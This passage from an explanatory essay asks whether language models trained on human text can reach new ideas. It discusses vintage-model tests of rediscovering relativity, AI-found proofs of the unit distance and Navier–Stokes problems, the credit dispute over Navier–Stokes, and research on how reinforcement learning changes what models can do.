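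Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has a different reason for doubt. He was a straight-A student who could predict what would be on the exam, then found as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. Next-token training gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what is expected but little at questioning it. As Millidge argued, it favours what people usually write, and what physicists wrote in 1905 nearly always agreed with Newton. This seems to me a stronger objection than Zahavy's, though it applies mainly to base models, because reinforcement learning can reward an unpopular answer if there is a way to check that it is right.

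### What would settle it

The vintage models built so far are too weak for their failures to be much evidence that a predictor can't reach ideas later than its data. They are weak partly because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Modern models train on far more, and a 1905 cutoff would leave less text than a 1930 one.

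Much of the old text is also badly transcribed. Software converts scanned pages into characters, and its mistakes leave nonsense in the training data. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it uses modern language models, which sometimes insert modern facts.

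More of the same training text wouldn't be enough to test whether a model could arrive at relativity. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly or entirely on English, but Einstein, Lorentz and Max Planck published much of their work in German. The debates that led to relativity also took place largely in journals, and the Royal Society's scientific papers make up only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's training text.

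Reinforcement learning on mathematics might make up for some of the missing text, because checking an answer in calculus or geometry doesn't reveal any later physics. But the developers would have to choose the problems carefully. A developer who knows that general relativity depends on the geometry of curved spaces could give the theory away by setting a lot of exercises on that geometry.

A decisive test would also need a model that can already solve hard problems in the physics of its own period, since otherwise a failure would be uninformative. The prompts should describe the open questions as physicists of the time saw them, including those that led nowhere. The model should be able to request the result of any experiment that was possible at the time. The test should cover several discoveries, chosen after training, so that a single leak or lucky guess can't decide the outcome.

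Scoring matters as much as training. If researchers collect 1,000 answers, nearly all of them bad, and the judge accepts 1 percent of the bad ones, they will have about ten false discoveries to report. It would be much safer to require equations that specialists can compare with Einstein's, or predictions such as the exact shift in Mercury's orbit, and to publish the number of failed attempts.

If a model succeeded under these conditions, that would be strong evidence that a system trained on human text can reach an idea that none of the writers had. A failure would be harder to interpret, because most physicists who had read everything published by 1905 didn't discover relativity either. Researchers can avoid the trouble with old scans and leaks by giving a current model a problem that nobody has solved.

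## The unit distance problem and the Navier–Stokes proof: new results from models trained on human text

OpenAI did this in 2026 with the unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

### Erdős's grid

Placing n points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using longer distances in the grid and shrinking it. If the points have whole-number coordinates, the squared distance between two of them is a sum of two squares. The number 65 can be written this way as 1 + 64 or 16 + 49, so each point away from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, which gives about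 8n pairs. With 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, each point has 32 others at a distance of √1,105. Larger products of suitable primes give more, but they need a larger grid.

With the best choice of number for each grid, the count is about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, though extremely slowly, so the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of the best possible arrangement, so no fixed exponent above 1 could hold for ever larger sets of points. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

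In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but as n grows it eventually exceeds the gain from any square grid.

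### The disproof in outline

Nine mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom and Sawin, checked the argument and simplified it. Their companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, includes comments from each of them on what the model did.

The points in Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces these with the integers of larger number systems called number fields, which mathematicians build by adding solutions of equations to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. Erdős's system has degree 2, while the proof uses fields of ever higher degree.

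If one of these fields has degree 2f, each number in it corresponds to a point with f coordinates, and each coordinate is a position in a plane. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a field in which any number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them.
2. Find many numbers of size 1. To do this, combine the field's prime factors in different ways and sort the combinations into classes. If 1,000 combinations fall into 10 classes, some class has at least 100 members, and comparing those members gives at least 100 numbers of size 1.
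3. Take the field's points inside a bounded region. Adding a number of size 1 to any point not too near the edge gives another point in the region.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. All the points now lie in a plane, and the pairs from step 3 are still one unit apart.

The gain comes from letting f grow. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are n = 100^f points and each is at distance 1 from 2^f others. Then 2^f is about n^0.15, so the number of pairs at distance 1 is about n^1.15. The exponent stays at 1.15 however large f gets, whereas in Erdős's grid it keeps falling as n grows. The exponent in the simplified proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute the conjecture.

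The proof also needs the points to stay densely packed as the degree rises, or too few would fit in the region. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build infinite towers of fields that meet this condition.

### How much of it was new

Most parts of the proof were already in the literature. Number theorists have used such towers for decades, for example to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a counting argument like the one in step 2 for another purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers with stronger properties than the proof needs. The new step was to fix the primes, let the degree grow, and apply the result to points in a plane. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that the model invented nothing fundamentally new.

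That step was easy to miss. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more of its points. Any choice of field gives the same count Erdős got, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He had thought of raising the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He warns against calling a proof obvious after seeing it finished.

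Timothy Gowers first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a machine reaching by trying many things. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert without a hint of k bits can try all the possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly

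2^k + t

where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. A 10-bit hint replaces about a thousand attempts, and a 40-bit hint replaces about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, his hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to use fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. He guesses that even with a few more hints the total is short. He also thinks that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about how few different distances n points can have would need a much longer set. Yet he would have recommended the new proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, and he expects harder ones soon.

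Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was also less surprised once he knew the result was a counterexample. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with number fields, and know the right theory. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians learned something about the problem from the proof. It shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they suspected, but it provides no new geometric tools.

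Other mathematicians who contributed to the companion paper rate the result higher. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out. Daniel Litt calls it the first result an AI has produced on its own that he finds exciting in itself, though he compares it to the few famous problems that turned out to have short, clever solutions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine of them would have found the counterexample if someone had gathered them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, but she adds that nobody had a reason to do so.

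The proof therefore fits part of the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models search quickly and recombine known techniques. In Boden's terms, it combines existing ideas and explores within existing rules, without changing those rules. But specialists had missed this combination for decades, and they judged the proof good enough for a leading journal. Very little human mathematics would count as new under a standard that excluded it.

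Wood also points out that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* partly addresses this by reporting that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a later model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average one took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the results, but not all, have passed a computer check, so the May result wasn't an isolated success.

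### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter instead of separate molecules. Engineers and weather forecasters use them, but nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Friction within the fluid tends to prevent this by smoothing the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each.

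On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that smooth solutions to the equations can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. In the solution, a fluid that starts at rest forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up, while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was making several terms in the equations grow without limit while cancelling precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

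OpenAI used a model more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It ran many copies as agents, which could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in around 50 hours that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can also break down. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

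After the groups had worked for a while, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had received such guidance. It ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 2 percent of the number in Olmo 3's general training text. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

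People had a larger part in the Navier–Stokes proof than in the unit distance result, which the model produced in one attempt. They judged which problem looked promising and decided when to share the agents' ideas. One could describe this as a search in which language models proposed ideas and people directed the effort with the help of software.

### Who had the idea

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, the pair had built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who tried to make the equations break down using the outside force, a term most experts left out. In August, with help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge used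 the method to prove that the Euler equations break down under such a force.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and says that its own Euler result covers the unforced case.

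Outsiders can't settle this without access to the training data. The dispute makes the Navier–Stokes proof weaker evidence of originality than the unit distance result, even if OpenAI's account is correct. The published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa already pointed to the outside force, and a rumour that someone has solved a famous problem is a valuable hint in Gowers's sense. The agents still had to get from these hints to a proof that nobody had published.

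### A checked proof that explains little

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every logical step, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. Someone still has to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem, because the kernel doesn't check this.

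The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that the institute will deliberately take its time evaluating the solution. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute can't consider a solution until at least two years after publication in an approved outlet, so it can't decide on the prize before September 2028. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

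On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that the equations break down with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this a stronger solution than OpenAI's. But the forced case has better support for now. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that the unforced proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair hadn't yet released, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed the proof.

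Many mathematicians were unhappy even with a correct proof. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that they are learning little from OpenAI's solution. The Week's *Proof* quotes a complaint in *Wired* that the company used brute force, when mathematicians want a method others can follow. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of their subject.

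These complaints are mostly about what mathematics is for. A proof can be new and correct without explaining much, so the complaints don't show that the model only copied, though they do bear on what kind of novelty it achieved. A proof that introduces a powerful concept usually helps with other problems, and mathematicians may need months to find out whether this one does.

The same question applies to a still more famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof, which he and Claude had written as 17 million lines of Lean, on the day of the second Navier–Stokes paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers had compared the code's statement with the accepted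 one using two independent tools and run the proof through several checkers, some written in different programming languages.

Alpöge chose the approach, and says that Claude then far outpaced him and supplied key steps, some of which he doesn't yet fully understand. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If they are right, the proof may contain something new of this kind. But Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary, and Understanding AI says the code is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains a new idea. The proof is the most important case to watch for people who think that models can only recombine existing ideas.

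### What a reward changes

None of these results came from a base model. OpenAI calls the model behind the unit distance result a general-purpose reasoning model, and developers train such models with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. So the results could be evidence of what prediction can do, or of what reinforcement learning can add to it.

The two kinds of training adjust the same network, but in pursuit of different things:

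Prediction: raise log P(the next token in the text)

Reinforcement: raise (reward − average reward) × log P(the model's own attempt)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

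Next-token prediction trains a model to give human mistakes the probability with which people make them, while reinforcement learning penalises mistakes however common they are. Reinforcement learning also rewards a method that nobody uses as much as the textbook one, and it encourages habits that published mathematics leaves out, such as checking a step or abandoning a dead end. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction tuning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and its chains of thought grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

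But a reward carries little information. When a program marks a 10,000-token attempt right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit, and the mark doesn't show which step was responsible. A textbook passage of the same length gives the model the correct next token at every position. It would be very hard to teach class field theory to a model through right and wrong marks alone.

### Yue's finding

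In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model solves a problem on a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

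1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did far better than the base models on the first attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. A made-up example with two problems shows how both can be true.

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
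| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 30% | 96% | 50% |

Here training made the model much more likely to solve A, but it no longer solved B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

We would expect this from the formula given earlier for training on preferences. In the ideal case, with a penalty of strength β for changing the model, a reward of 1 for a right answer multiplies its odds by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. That raises a chance of one in 1,000 to about 96 percent, but a chance of one in a trillion to only about one in 45 million.

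Another 2025 study, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, suggests that the rewards are less important. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one of the Qwen models improved by about 29 percentage points when the rewards were correct and by about 21 when they were random. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out an ability the model already had. But random rewards largely failed to improve other families of models, and later researchers found signs that Qwen had seen some of the test problems in training.

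### Evidence that training can add abilities

Counting any right answer as a success overstates the base model's ability. In some contests the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would find such an answer about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked a sample of the reasoning by hand and found that much of it was valid. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning, and required both it and the answer to be right, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts.

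Yue's models may also have had too little training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. On some kinds of puzzle, the original model failed every attempt, while the trained one nearly always succeeded. Training helped most on tasks where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, they saw the same narrowing as Yue. They also started with a model that had already been trained on a larger model's written reasoning, rather than with a pure base model.

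Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment using made-up operations on strings of letters. The model first learned each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled it to solve problems that combined more than two, but training it to imitate correct solutions to the two-operation problems didn't. This result is relevant to Abreu and colleagues' finding that a model could recall single facts but rarely combine them.

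In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported experiments that may explain the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had learned at every stage. Reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could do reliably. It added little when the model had already mastered the problems, or when they were so hard that it never succeeded. The model could carry a skill into a new setting only if it had already had at least a little exposure to that setting.

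All this work used models far smaller than those behind the new proofs. The distinction between gaining a new ability and making an existing one more likely can also be overstated. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so in that sense it could always have produced the proof. Suppose a proof needs 50 choices and the model makes each correctly 10 percent of the time. The chance of getting them all right is one in 10⁵⁰, and no computer could ever make enough attempts. If training raises each choice to 90 percent, the chance is about 0.5 percent, and a few hundred attempts should be enough. Making each correct choice nine times more likely therefore lets the model find a proof that it could never have found in practice.

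### Two readings of the proofs

On one reading, the model's ability came from next-token prediction. The unit distance proof depends on specialised theory that the model can hardly have learned from having its answers marked right or wrong, and Wood's remark suggests that the main obstacle for people was bringing the right knowledge together. A model trained to predict the whole literature already has that knowledge before reinforcement learning, which then trained the model to use it persistently and accurately.

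The other reading is that prediction was only a starting point. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so most of what they wrote about it presumably supported it. By Millidge's argument, a good predictor of that text would tend to support the conjecture too. Yet Shankar reports that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to construct a counterexample. He also says it went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Papers seldom record that kind of search, so there is little of it to imitate, whereas a reward for correct answers encourages it directly.

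Prediction and reinforcement learning together explain the evidence better than either does alone. Prediction provided the theory and enough skill for some attempts to succeed, and reinforcement learning probably provided much of the persistence and control that a long proof requires. To measure how much each contributed, someone would have to give the base version of OpenAI's model the same problem and the same amount of computing. OpenAI measured how its models' success on the unit distance problem changed with computing time, but it hasn't released a base version for others to test.

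Next-token prediction isn't necessary in every field. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. But even random chess moves sometimes lead to a win, which gives a program something to reinforce. A model that had read no mathematics would produce almost no correct proofs to learn from.

### Whether a reasoning model is still a next-token predictor

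In Shanahan's strict sense, a reasoning model is the same kind of function as a base model, because it still returns probabilities for the next token. One such system disproved Erdős's conjecture, and anyone who says that writing one token at a time makes real reasoning impossible has to explain how it did so.

Reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean, though. When a base model gives a token 40 percent, it estimates that the text will continue that way in 40 percent of such cases, and we can check that estimate against real text. After reinforcement learning, 40 percent is how often the model will choose that token in pursuit of a reward, so there is no text to check it against. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed an effect of this kind. The base model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often they were right, and post-training made the match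 much worse.

So "next-token predictor" describes a reasoning model's output but only part of its training. The argument that human data sets a ceiling applies to a perfect imitator, but a model rewarded for correct proofs isn't trained only to imitate. Sutton's objection that prediction gives a model no goal is also much weaker in mathematics, where a program can check proofs and, as he accepts, finding one can be a goal. Both objections are stronger where answers are hard to check, such as in judging a short story or planning a clinical trial, because a model has to rely more on what people have written.
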